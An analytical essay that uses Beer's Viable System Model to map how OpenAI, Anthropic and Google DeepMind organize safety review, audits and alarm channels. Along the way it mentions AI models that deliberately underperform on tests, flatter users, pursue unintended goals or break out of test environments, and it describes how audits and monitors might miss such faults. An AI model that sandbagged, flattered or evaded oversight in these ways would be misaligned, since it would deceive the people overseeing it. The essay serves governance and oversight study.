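# Diagnosing AI developers' safety oversight with the Viable System Model

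## What the Viable System Model says

The Viable System Model (VSM) is a theory of the functions an organization must perform, and the information channels that must connect them, for the organization to survive. The British operations researcher Stafford Beer (1926–2002) developed it between the 1950s and the 1970s, and consultants have since used it to diagnose companies, public services and governments. They typically find that a feedback channel is missing or has to carry more information than it can.

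Companies that build advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have this kind of problem. Their staff test new AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and somebody then has to decide whether to train a model further, use it inside the company or release it. Whether a bad test result reaches that person in time, and in a form they can act on, depends on the company's channels. The person may still not act on it, and much of the disagreement over the VSM's usefulness here is about this difference between receiving a result and acting on it.

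In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) traced the idea to 1947–1948, when he was an army psychologist running a unit of 180 young soldiers who could not read or write. The unit struck visitors as an organic whole, and Beer came to suspect that the same regularities govern individuals and the groups they form. He pursued the idea in the steel industry, where he worked as a production controller and in operations research, the use of mathematics to plan industrial and military work. By 1960 he had mapped a mathematical model of the brain onto a company that made steel rods. Few readers could follow the set theory, so *Brain of the Firm* (1972) restated the model in the vocabulary of the nervous system. *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) derived it again from first principles. *The science of the unknowable*, a history of Beer's work, traces all of it to his conviction that the world can always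 surprise us and that nobody can master it through knowledge.

Stafford Beer used "viable" in its dictionary sense of capable of independent existence. An organization, such as a tobacco company, can be viable without being good or safe for other people.

### The functions, in a bakery chain

This section uses a chain of twenty bakeries as an example, since Beer said he had applied the model to a bakery, among other businesses. The definitions follow *The Viable System Model and the Taxonomy of Organizational Pathologies* (Pérez Ríos, 2025).

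System 1 consists of the units that do the organization's primary work. In the bakery chain, these are the twenty shops, each of which bakes and sells bread under its own manager. The accounts department is not part of System 1, because producing accounts is not the chain's primary work.

Even twenty competent shop managers will get in one another's way. If flour runs short and each manager doubles the next order to be safe, the warehouse empties. Orders then collapse, and a month later the warehouse overflows. System 2 is whatever damps these swings, such as a shared delivery timetable or a common order form. It supports the shops without giving them commands.

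System 3 manages the chain's present operations. An operations director divides money, ovens and staff among the shops and agrees with each manager what the shop will deliver in return. Most of what the director hears from the shops is what their managers choose to report. System 3* ("three-star") is a separate channel for checking the work directly, without going through the managers. For example, an inspector arrives unannounced and compares the fridge's temperature with the log. These inspections help the director oversee the shops, but they don't provide any oversight of the director.

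System 4 looks outward and ahead, at things like the price of wheat or a supermarket that has started baking its own bread. System 5 decides what the chain is, including whether it would still be a bakery chain if it earned most of its money from coffee. Beer thought it was "a profoundly difficult job" to say who belongs in System 5, because shareholders, employees, managers and customers all have different answers to what business they are in.

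The model also has an algedonic channel, named from the Greek words for pain and pleasure, which carries urgent alarms past the normal hierarchy to the top. Routine reports can miss such problems because shop managers summarize their week for the operations director, who summarizes twenty shops for the board, and the resulting averages don't show that one bag of flour had glass in it. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for overseeing the AI agents that companies deploy, describes the channel as a severity signal that reaches accountable authority without filtering. In one version, an alarm moves up a level only if the level below fails to fix the fault within a set time, so a blocked drain that the shop clears in time goes no further. An alarm can also start outside the organization, as when System 4 picks up the news that a flour supplier has recalled a batch.

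The five systems are functions, not departments, so one person may perform most of them in a single shop. Each shop still needs all five because it is itself a viable system. The oven and the counter are its System 1, and the staff rota is its System 2. The manager acts as System 3 when she sets the day's baking and as System 4 when she notices a café opening across the road. The chain may in turn belong to a food group, as one of several operating units. Beer called this recursion. Every viable system contains viable systems and sits inside one, and the same structure repeats at every level. Only the units of System 1 are viable systems themselves; a delivery timetable, for example, could not survive on its own.

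Because of recursion, a shop manager is System 3 of her shop and part of System 1 of the chain, so two people discussing her role can easily mean different things. A diagnosis therefore has to name its system in focus, the level of organization it is about. This still leaves some choice, because Beer accepted that any viable system belongs to an infinite number of such nested series, and he called its boundaries arbitrary. The shop, for example, is part of its high street as well as its company.

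### Ashby's law of requisite variety

This division of labour rests on a theorem by W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Ashby measured a system's complexity by its variety, the number of distinguishable states it can take.

Suppose that one of D possible disturbances strikes a system. A regulator sees which one it is and picks one of R responses, and the disturbance and the response together fix the outcome. Suppose also that under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, so that a regulator who always does the same thing reduces nothing. Then the number of different outcomes, O, cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses:

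O ≥ D / R

An oven with a bad thermostat runs too hot each morning by a whole number of degrees from 1 to 12, so there are twelve possible errors. A correction dial has three settings, which lower the temperature by 1, 2 or 3 degrees. If the baker never touches the dial, the twelve errors produce twelve different temperatures. If she reads the thermometer first and chooses the setting accordingly, she can fully correct errors of 1, 2 and 3 degrees. She can reduce errors of 4, 5 and 6 to 3 degrees, errors of 7, 8 and 9 to 6, and errors of 10, 11 and 12 to 9. That leaves four possible temperatures, which is the fewest she can achieve. Under any one setting, each error produces a different temperature, so three settings can bring at most three errors to the same temperature, and twelve errors must produce at least 12 / 3 = 4 temperatures. To get the same temperature every morning, she needs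 a dial with twelve settings.

With variety measured in logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

The thermostat generates about 3.58 bits of variety and the dial can remove about 1.58, which leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes. Cyberneticians often quote the law as "only variety can destroy variety".

The lower limit depends on the condition about different outcomes. Sometimes the situation itself absorbs some of the disturbance, so that up to k disturbances lead to the same outcome even when the response stays the same. The limit is then D / (k × R), though a given regulator may be unable to reach it. If pairs of neighbouring temperatures produce identical loaves, k is 2, and the limit falls from four kinds of loaf to two. The baker can get down only to three, because her settings are so close together that at most four different errors can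 end up in the same pair.

The law follows from arithmetic, not experiment. When people told Beer that it was a tautology, he replied that "all mathematics is either tautologous or wrong". That is a fair reply, but the law still applies only where its conditions hold, which is hard to establish in an organization. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong for a bakery chain, let alone what each response to each problem would lead to. The law also counts outcomes without ranking them, so a regulator with plenty of responses may still choose bad ones. It can show that some schemes of control are bound to fail, but not that any particular scheme will work.

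Beer drew a practical rule from it. When a regulator has less variety than the thing it regulates, somebody has to reduce the variety coming in, increase the variety going out, or both. For example, a fixed menu limits what customers can ask of a shop, and a recipe book lets twenty kitchens use what one good baker knows. Giving shop managers real discretion does more than either, because twenty people on the spot can respond to more situations than one head office can. This is the model's main argument for autonomy. Beer wrote that the "simple" control systems managers ask for "cannot go right".

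More information helps only to the extent that the people receiving it can respond to it in different ways, which is easy to overlook when looking for missing channels. Beer's example from psychiatry shows why. Psychiatrists have a vast vocabulary for mental illness, since perhaps no two patients have ever had quite the same syndrome, but when Beer was writing they had only a handful of treatments: psychoanalysis, convulsive therapy, tranquillizers, deep narcosis and surgery. A finer diagnosis does little for the patient if it leads to one of the same few treatments.

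### Present against future, and who settles it

An organization has to cope with next year's disturbances as well as today's, and the two jobs compete for the same money. *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (2025), which uses the VSM to think about AI agents in a factory-building video game, describes this as a conflict between System 3's efficiency and System 4's flexibility. In the bakery chain, the operations director wants every oven full of white loaves, while the planner wants one oven kept free to try out rye because she thinks white bread is in decline, and both may be right.

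Beer joined Systems 3 and 4 in a loop in which each restrains the other, so that neither wins outright. Pérez Ríos calls this loop the organization's "adaptation organ". One of Beer's axioms requires the two sides to have equal variety. If the planner has a staff of thirty and the operations director has one assistant, proposals arrive faster than anyone can check whether the ovens can handle them. If the planner works alone, her ideas are dropped because nobody in operations has to respond to them. Another axiom requires System 5 to have as much variety as the loop between Systems 3 and 4 leaves unresolved.

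The bakery chain's board must be able to settle disputes that the director and the planner cannot settle between themselves, by reference to the chain's purpose. It doesn't need to know everything they know. This is what Beer meant by saying that System 5 "closes" the model. The board therefore depends on the two of them really arguing their cases. If System 4 is weak, the board hears only one side, and Beer warned that board members who rose through operations then tend to go back to running them.

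Beer wrote both balances as equalities, but a board cannot count the possible states of its planning department. The balances are therefore more useful for checking whether the two sides are roughly in proportion than as equations to solve.

### Necessary, sufficient, and not an analogy

Beer claimed that every organism or organization able to maintain its identity independently in a shared environment has "five necessary and sufficient subsystems". The claim implies that an organization lacking any of the five will eventually fail, and that one in which all five work and communicate needs no other function to survive. Beer called the number arbitrary, since someone who divided the functions differently might have counted four or seven. But he insisted on the closure by System 5, because without it the organization has no identity to preserve.

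People often asked Beer what was left to diagnose, since an organization that exists to be studied must already be viable. He answered that its days might be numbered, like those of buggy-whip makers, or that it might exist without being effective, for which he cited universities. This is a sensible answer for a consultant, but it makes the claim that viability depends on all five functions hard to falsify. A defender of the model can say that a company still trading without a System 4 has not failed yet, and that a company that went bankrupt with all five functions must have had one that worked badly.

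Beer accepted that the model should be falsifiable. He reported that people had mapped more and more systems onto it, from insurance companies to honeybee colonies, and that none had falsified it. But his own applications were all paid consultancies, and he said nobody had kept a systematic archive of cases. Survey researchers have since tried to test the model more directly.

Beer was sensitive to the charge that he had merely drawn an analogy between a firm and a body. He saw analogy as an early stage of the work, in which someone notices that management reports are a bit like nerves, though the likeness may fail somewhere unexpected. To build a scientific model, the investigator then describes both systems rigorously and keeps only the relations that hold in both, as the law of gravitation holds for an apple and for any other falling object. Beer meant his rules to hold for a brain and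 a firm in this way, because both are viable systems and not because one resembles the other.

Such a description may use one element of the model to represent many elements of the real system, as long as it preserves the relations between them. Mathematicians call this a homomorphism, and Beer gave the condition as f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). For example, the chain gets the same total cost whether it adds up the loaves from three shifts and converts the sum into cost, or costs each shift and adds the results. But it cannot then tell from the total which shift burnt the bread. Beer thought this loss of detail acceptable if the modeller chose it deliberately and remembered it.

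Beer argued that every system maps onto every other under some transformation. He illustrated this with Ashby's joke that the Rock of Gibraltar is a good model of the brain for anyone interested only in its extension in space and time. But if any system can be mapped onto any other, showing that a company can be described as five functions proves very little. The mapping's value depends on whether it captures what matters, and Beer conceded that investigators may know their picture of a large system is incomplete "without having the faintest idea" of what is missing.

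### What has been written about the model and AI

Writers on AI have used the VSM at almost every scale except that of the individual AI developer. Pérez Ríos matches the risks of AI at seven levels, from the single person to the planet, to his catalogue of organizational faults. For example, a society with no independent audits of AI's effects on vulnerable groups lacks a System 3*, and a country with national and local bodies for AI but nothing in between lacks a level of recursion. His examples are mostly hypothetical countries and agencies, so they show how widely the VSM's terms can be applied but not whether the diagnoses are right.

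Others have looked at organizations that use AI. *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education* (2025) presents generative AI as a way to relieve an overburdened System 3 in universities that have to evaluate hundreds of research outputs. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) applies only Ashby's law, using the case of Klarna, a payments company that handed much of its customer service to an AI assistant. The assistant reportedly handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and settled routine queries in under two minutes, compared with a human average of eleven. The gain was in simple, frequent cases, but the company had read it as a gain for the whole service. Some writers on AI alignment have also used the five systems to sketch how agents might nest inside larger agents, though this work is more about the theory of agency than about companies.

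Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, come closest to diagnosing AI developers with the model. They first apply it to AI models, and interpret a chatbot that flatters its users as having a weak System 5 and one that makes things up as having a poor connection between Systems 3 and 4. They then turn to the companies, where incident reports, emergency shutdown switches and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) can all count as attempts to build algedonic channels. They think it "entirely plausible" that the organizations behind the leading models are "structurally non-viable in Beer's sense". They consider these companies generally too slow to govern their own products, too opaque to explain them, too exposed commercially to pause, and too weakly coordinated to align safety with deployment.

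Fletcher and Khan apply this judgement to a whole class of companies without examining any one of them function by function. Their chapters on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others use a different method, Critical Pathway Analysis, which works backwards from a product to the technical and economic choices behind it. "Non-viable" is also an odd word for what they describe, because Beer's term refers to survival, and a company can survive very well while being slow, opaque and dangerous to other people.

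In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask who inside each leading AI developer has the authority to stop a model. They take one point from cybernetics, that a feedback loop gives control only if the information arrives while somebody can still change the result. Their proposals rely mainly on named decision-makers and outside supervisors, and they do not sort the companies' teams into Beer's functions.

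As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full VSM diagnosis of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or any other named AI developer. Any account of which team performs which function at these companies is therefore reconstructed from public documents and can miss whatever the companies left out of them.

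## How AI developers' safety review maps onto the model

To place a company's safety bodies in Beer's scheme, we need to know who tests a model, who gives advice, who decides, and who can overrule the decision. The large developers explain much of this in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which risks they test for and who may approve a model's training, use or release. A framework describes how a company intends to work, but its staff may not always follow it.

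### OpenAI

OpenAI's main framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, dates from April 2025, and the company has been rewriting it since the summer of 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published that version by early December. The company had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "Critical" capability, the level at which it requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, gave the Astra model that rating for cybersecurity, apparently under the old rules.

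OpenAI staff start the review by running a standard set of automated tests on every frontier model the company plans to release, and on any AI agent for internal use that substantially extends the frontier of capability. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, whose members judge whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper research first. If it has crossed one, they also read a Safeguards Report on the planned protections. They can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different release conditions. They try to keep their recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

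"OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, makes the decision. Leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the process and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework, or ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

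In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets Californian and European law. It places the Safety and Security Committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older framework "the foundation" of its approach, so the advisory group's role has not changed.

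That summer, it became less clear who does the testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, OpenAI had divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The two accounts agree that different people now lead on different subjects, but disagree about whether those people still form a team.

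### Anthropic

The newest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) appears to be 3.4, which took effect on July 8 and was the fifth version in under five months. The policy's central document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report describes the risks of the company's released models and of its riskier internal ones, and explains whether the benefits justify those risks.

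Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write the draft, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do with its models. They send the decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only afterwards. The Trust's trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors.

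The order changes when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose. The board and the Trust must then both approve the report. Since April, the trustees can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of changes (Anthropic, 2026).

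The RSO's many other duties include approving decisions to develop or deploy models, checking major contracts against the policy, making sure the policy has enough resources, interpreting it where it is unclear and proposing changes to it. The RSO also receives reports from staff who think the company is breaking the policy. Staff can report anonymously, and they can go instead to at least one executive who does not answer to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member.

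### Google DeepMind

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, then at version 3.0, centers on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. These levels cover misuse, the automation of machine-learning research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

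Under an earlier version, from February 2025, internal councils were to approve the company's response when a model neared one of these levels. Its examples were Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Google DeepMind is an operating unit of a much larger company, so Google's council sits one level of recursion above the other two. Any placement of these councils in the Viable System Model is less certain than the placements for OpenAI and Anthropic because it rests on older text.

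### Three levels of recursion

The natural system in focus is the company. Its System 1 is the teams that build and run its models, since that is its primary work. System 3 is whoever controls launches and resources across those teams. At OpenAI this is Leadership, and at Anthropic it is the CEO and the RSO. The boards and Anthropic's Trust come closest to System 5. The best candidates for System 3* are the staff who test a model themselves instead of relying on its builders' reports.

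One level down, the system in focus is a team that develops a single model. Such a team can be viable in Beer's sense, because former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, though they needed other people's money and chips. Within the team, the researchers who prepare data and run the training are System 1. Shared schedules for the chips are System 2, and the lead who divides the chips among experiments is System 3. Someone who forecasts what the model's next version will be able to do performs System 4.

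OpenAI has been moving some of its safety review down to this level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, starts its list of safeguards with the sandboxes that contain models during research, then covers internal use and release. A review only before release would come too late for a model that can do damage during training.

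The sector is one level up, with the developers as its operating units and the regulators as part of its management. Many of its rules began with the developers, who wrote the first frameworks voluntarily. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits those frameworks as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A shared format like this is System 2 work because it lets people compare different developers' warnings, while the power to enforce it belongs to System 3.

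The sector needs coordination because the developers' safeguards depend on one another. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it confirms that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. If several developers adopt this rule and one of them cuts its safeguards sharply, the others can each cut theirs nearly as far, and every cut will look small next to the existing risk. Shop managers in the bakery chain caused the same kind of problem when they doubled their flour orders, and no single manager could have stopped it.

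Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and thinks third parties with authority over all the leading developers would probably be the best way to carry out the recommendations. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI likewise asks for harmonized frameworks, stronger public institutions to test models before release, and joint action to pace development. In Beer's terms, both companies are asking for a stronger System 2 and System 3 above them.

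It is doubtful whether the sector is a viable system. Nobody can define the industry's purpose on its behalf, so it has no System 5, and its regulators answer to different governments. OpenAI's legal structure follows these divisions. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, while OpenAI Ireland Limited provides the models in the EU, where its own board oversees their systemic risks. The Irish board is therefore at the top of the unit that European regulators deal with, but well below the top of the company that trains the models. Beer expected overlaps of this kind, but they mean that anyone diagnosing "the sector" has to specify which sector they mean.

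Staff who test models for dangerous abilities have different roles at the company and sector levels. For the company they are System 3*, because their results reach senior management without passing through the people who built the model. For the sector they are part of System 1, and their results reach a regulator in a document that the company wrote about itself, much as a shop manager's weekly summary reaches the operations director. A developer can therefore have an excellent internal audit channel while the sector has none, and no improvement in the company's own testing will give the sector one.

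The table is a reconstruction from public documents. The companies do not describe themselves in Beer's terms, and each body is placed according to what it is allowed to do, regardless of its title.

| Level | Body | Function | Text behind the placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model team | Researchers who train the model | System 1 | Inferred: they do the team's primary work |
| Model team | Whoever lets a training run continue | System 3 | OpenAI wants safety documentation before a frontier run goes on |
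| Company | OpenAI's standard tests and report formats | System 2 | Every covered model goes through the same suite (OpenAI) |
| Company | OpenAI's leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement | System 3*, perhaps also 1 and 2 | They lead research on these risks and report to the head of safety (Constantin) |
| Company | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Adviser to System 3 | It recommends, and cannot "filibuster" (OpenAI) |
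| Company | OpenAI Leadership | System 3, with part of System 5 | It funds safeguards, accepts remaining risks and makes "all final decisions" (OpenAI) |
| Company | OpenAI's board and its safety committee | System 5 | The board may reverse a decision (OpenAI) |
| Company | Anthropic's risk experts | System 3* | They assess the risks and draft the Risk Report (Anthropic) |
| Company | Anthropic's CEO and RSO | System 3 | They make "the ultimate determination" on the assessment and on later plans (Anthropic) |
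| Company | Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | System 5 | Both must approve a report that depends on marginal risk (Anthropic) |
| Company | Anthropic's noncompliance reports | Algedonic channel, in part | Staff can go around the RSO (Anthropic) |
| Company | Google DeepMind's two councils | Probably System 3 | The February 2025 framework had such councils approve responses |
| Sector | The developers | System 1 | Inferred: they do the sector's primary work |
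| Sector | EU Code of Practice | System 2 | Signatories define measurable risk tiers (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*) |
| Sector | Californian and EU authorities | System 3, each for its own territory | Developers must publish a framework and comply with it (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*) |
| Sector | Outside reviewers and embedded assessors | System 3* | They examine a developer's models or reasoning for themselves (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*; Anthropic) |

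### Where a safety team belongs

Safety teams are the hardest to place in the model because most of them do several jobs. The model allows a team to have more than one role, but what we expect of the team, and so how we diagnose a failure, depends on which role we assign it.

If safety research is part of the company's primary work, the safety team belongs to System 1, beside the teams that train models. This kind of work already sustains whole organizations outside the developers. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, the four groups that OpenAI chose as its first embedded assessors, all exist to study or test AI. A System 1 safety team has its own manager and plans, and it competes with the other teams for computing power, so a diagnosis should check whether it gets enough. It shouldn't be expected to hold up other teams' launches, because it has no authority over them. Someone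 outside the team also needs to check its findings.

A team that writes the common tests and defines what counts as a dangerous result is doing System 2 work. System 2 has no power of command, so the team's inability to stop a release is not a fault. It fails when two launches need the same testers in the same week, or when the biology and cybersecurity specialists mean different things by "high risk". OpenAI's division of the work by subject makes such failures more likely. Constantin wrote that no single team now "holds the whole picture", which could mean that standards will diverge or that nobody will add up the risks. OpenAI replied that all the leads report to one head of safety. This mainly addresses the concern about adding up the risks. It does less to keep standards consistent, since three specialists can report to the same person and still measure things differently.

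If the team can stop a launch, it performs part of System 3. This may be more responsibility than people who want a safety veto have in mind, because System 3 manages operations as a whole, and the team would be accountable for delays as well as harm. Anthropic's RSO fits this description quite well, with a say over approvals and resources. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not, although its long list of reports and reviews might suggest otherwise to an outsider. Leadership appoints the group and can decide without it, and the CEO has the final say on launches.

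System 3* suits a team that inspects the work directly. The team needs access that the AI model's builders cannot withhold, and it should not have to check its own work. By Constantin's account, OpenAI's Preparedness team both assessed dangers and designed ways to contain them, so it would have been poorly placed to audit the containment. Anthropic plans a more direct check, which it calls "eyes on everything". It wants to log all critical AI development activity and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems.

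System 3* serves System 3, so even a perfect version would give nobody a way to stop a CEO who learns from it that a model is dangerous and launches the model anyway. For this reason, advocates of internal audit would have the checkers report to the board.

It therefore makes more sense to map activities onto the model than teams, and then to ask which activities one person should not combine. Anthropic's RSO is a good test because the same officer approves deployments, interprets the rules for approving them, proposes changes to those rules, and receives complaints that somebody has broken them. In a small company this may be the only practical arrangement, and it gives the decisions to someone who knows the policy well. But it also means that the RSO could make a doubtful approval and then receive the complaint about it. Anthropic has evidently considered this, since it gives staff other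 people to report to, but the RSO still interprets the policy, so an employee may complain that a launch broke the rules when the RSO has already ruled that it did not.

### Functions with no visible holder

System 4 is the hardest function to find in the safety documents, though they do describe some of its work. OpenAI's advisory group can recommend investments that future models will require. The company also lists dangers it does not yet formally track, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests, and has committed to studying them further. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported plans for a Frontier Risk Council to connect outside security practitioners with OpenAI's teams, which would give the company outside knowledge in that one field.

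Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap comes closer to what Beer had in mind. It sets public goals for better safeguards, and the company admits that these goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", which is almost exactly Beer's conflict between Systems 3 and 4. However, the policy makes the RSO responsible for carrying it out and for approving launches, and gives nobody the separate job of defending next year's safety work against this month's release. The companies employ people who think about the future, and some of them may do this in practice, but the public documents do not give them a position that requires System 3 to respond to them.

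It is clear who fills the System 5 role, but they usually intervene only in exceptional cases. OpenAI's CEO funds the safeguards and also decides how much risk the company will accept, which is as much a policy question as an operational one. By the time the CEO approves a launch, one person has already weighed both sides of the argument, and the board has to reopen the matter if it wants to hear them separately.

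Anthropic requires its board's approval only if an argument about marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision. Such an argument would use a claim about the outside world, namely what other developers are doing, to justify the company's present operations. This is where Beer would have wanted System 5 to step in. But the people who prepare the report have considerable discretion over whether approval is required, because they could give three reasons for going ahead and treat competitors as the least important.

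The algedonic channel is also incomplete. Automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press can trigger OpenAI's plan for safety incidents. Staff then assess the incident's severity and notify the "appropriate internal teams". If a severe risk develops quickly, the advisory group can use a fast track and its chair contacts Leadership. None of these provisions alerts the board automatically. The board can ask for information at any time, but it has to suspect that something is wrong before it asks.

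Under Anthropic's policy, the company promptly tells the board about a staff report only after investigating it, substantiating it and finding a material safety risk. This spares directors from false alarms. But the policy sets no deadline for the investigation, unlike the version of Beer's channel that works by time limits. A serious report that takes months to confirm may first reach the board in the quarterly update, among all the other reports.

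## Why cyberneticians look for missing or overloaded channels

If a serious complaint at Anthropic took three months to reach the board, a cybernetician would look at the route it took before asking whether the directors cared. Even conscientious directors can't act on a warning they haven't received, and a warning can get lost without anyone trying to hide it. A tester might shorten it to fit a form, a manager might average it with nine good results, and a director might read the summary after the launch. Replacing the director would not help, because the next one would get the same summary at the same time. Fletcher and Khan think this failure is common in organizations that have plenty of data but whose people filter out the danger signals or treat them as "administrative irritants".

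Channels are also easier to investigate than motives. An outsider can rarely tell what a chief executive would do with bad news, but emails, meeting papers and test logs show when the news arrived and how much of it had been lost on the way. Even someone who suspects that a company's leaders are reckless has reason to start with channels, because leaders can't claim that nobody told them once there is proof that a warning reached them.

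### The four stages of a diagnosis

José Pérez Ríos summarizes his diagnostic procedure, the fullest published, in *The Viable System Model and the Taxonomy of Organizational Pathologies*. He works from the top down, first settling what the organization is, what it is for and where it ends. He thinks a diagnosis without this step "makes no sense". Observers often disagree about an organization's purpose, and Pérez Ríos cites Beer's maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does". Suppose a developer's mission statement is about safety, but most of its staff and computing power go into product launches. A diagnostician following Beer's maxim would start from the launches. The diagnostician must also settle the company's boundary, for example whether it includes the contractors who test its models.

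In the second stage, the diagnostician divides the organization into levels of recursion, so that each level deals with a manageable part of the outside world. Pérez Ríos makes a table with a row for each level and a column for each relevant factor, such as the laws that apply and the people affected. The table helps expose problems that no one is responsible for. For instance, two teams may each test their own model thoroughly while no one tests what happens when customers use the two models together.

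In the third stage, the diagnostician examines one level at a time, asking whether each function and channel exists, has what it needs, and does its job. The developers' safety frameworks mostly cover the first question and contain much less about the second. Answering the third requires records of what staff did. In the fourth stage, the diagnostician checks that the levels fit together, and especially that the people who set policy at each level are in touch with one another. For example, a board might favour caution while a model team earns its bonuses by meeting release dates.

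Pérez Ríos also catalogued 26 pathologies, or recurring faults, in three groups. Four are structural: a level is missing, or lines of responsibility between levels are tangled. Seventeen are functional and affect one of the five systems or the organization as a whole. The remaining five affect information systems and communication channels. He compares the names of these pathologies to the names of diseases, which let two doctors discuss a patient quickly.

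Six of these faults matter most for safety review. Pérez Ríos defines each in only a sentence or two, so the signs to look for inside an AI developer are extrapolated from his definitions.

### Checks and alarms

An organization with an undeveloped System 3* has no adequate way to look directly into its own operations, so bad practice there can continue unnoticed. At an AI developer with this weakness, senior managers would know about a model only from its builders' reports. Testers would get the version the builders chose, on a date agreed in advance, and could not open the training logs. If a report was wrong, a customer or journalist would usually be the one to discover it.

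The best evidence against this fault would be a record of unannounced checks that contradicted a team's own account and led to a change. A long series of checks that found no problems is harder to interpret, because the work may have been good or the checks may have been weak.

A company can do a great deal of testing and still lack a System 3* channel. In *Appendix Diagnosing the System*, Beer (1985) described System 3* as "sporadic" and "high-variety" intervention in actual operations, with audit as the typical case. He also warned that people were especially likely to misinterpret this function and System 2. A standard set of tests that staff run on every model does System 2 work by making models comparable. But the tests are regular, the builders know what is coming, and the results cover only what the designers thought to measure. An auditor who spends a day reading the logs of one training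 run may notice something that nobody had thought to test for.

Nobody can spend a day on every run, so auditors have to take samples. Suppose that a developer carries out 1,000 training and test runs in a quarter, and that its auditors pick 2% of them at random. Suppose also that ten of the runs have a fault that an auditor would recognize. Each faulty run has a 98% chance of escaping the audit, so the chance of catching at least one is

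1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. With 50 faulty runs, the chance is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If the auditors recognize the fault only half the time when it is in front of them, the second figure falls to about 40%.

These odds are reasonable for a recurring fault. If ten runs go wrong each quarter, the auditors have about a 55% chance of catching at least one within a year. One may be enough, because they can use its cause to find the others. The odds also improve as the fault affects more runs.

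Auditors who check 20 of 1,000 runs have a 2% chance of finding a fault that occurs only once. To raise that to 90%, they would have to check 900 runs, and they might still reach the faulty one after the damage was done. The company can accept those odds for a badly labelled data file, but not for a model that has broken out of its test environment.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reaches the same limit. It proposes that auditors question the staff responsible for a piece of AI research, without AI assistance, to find out whether any human understands it. If staff would fail a quarter of such audits, 17 audits chosen at random give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail only one in twenty, the same chance takes 90 audits. Random selection works well for detecting a general loss of understanding,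 which is the proposal's aim. For rarer failures, the researchers suggest that auditors look for warning signs, such as work that no human seems to have reviewed.

Rare and grave faults therefore need an alarm, which Beer called the algedonic channel. An alarm can monitor every run because it checks for only a few things, such as an attempt to connect to an outside network. It will miss faults its designers did not foresee, which an auditor might spot, so alarms and audits cannot replace each other. *The CASE Framework* cites a similar argument that an audit at one point in time cannot be the only oversight of AI agents that choose their own course of action.

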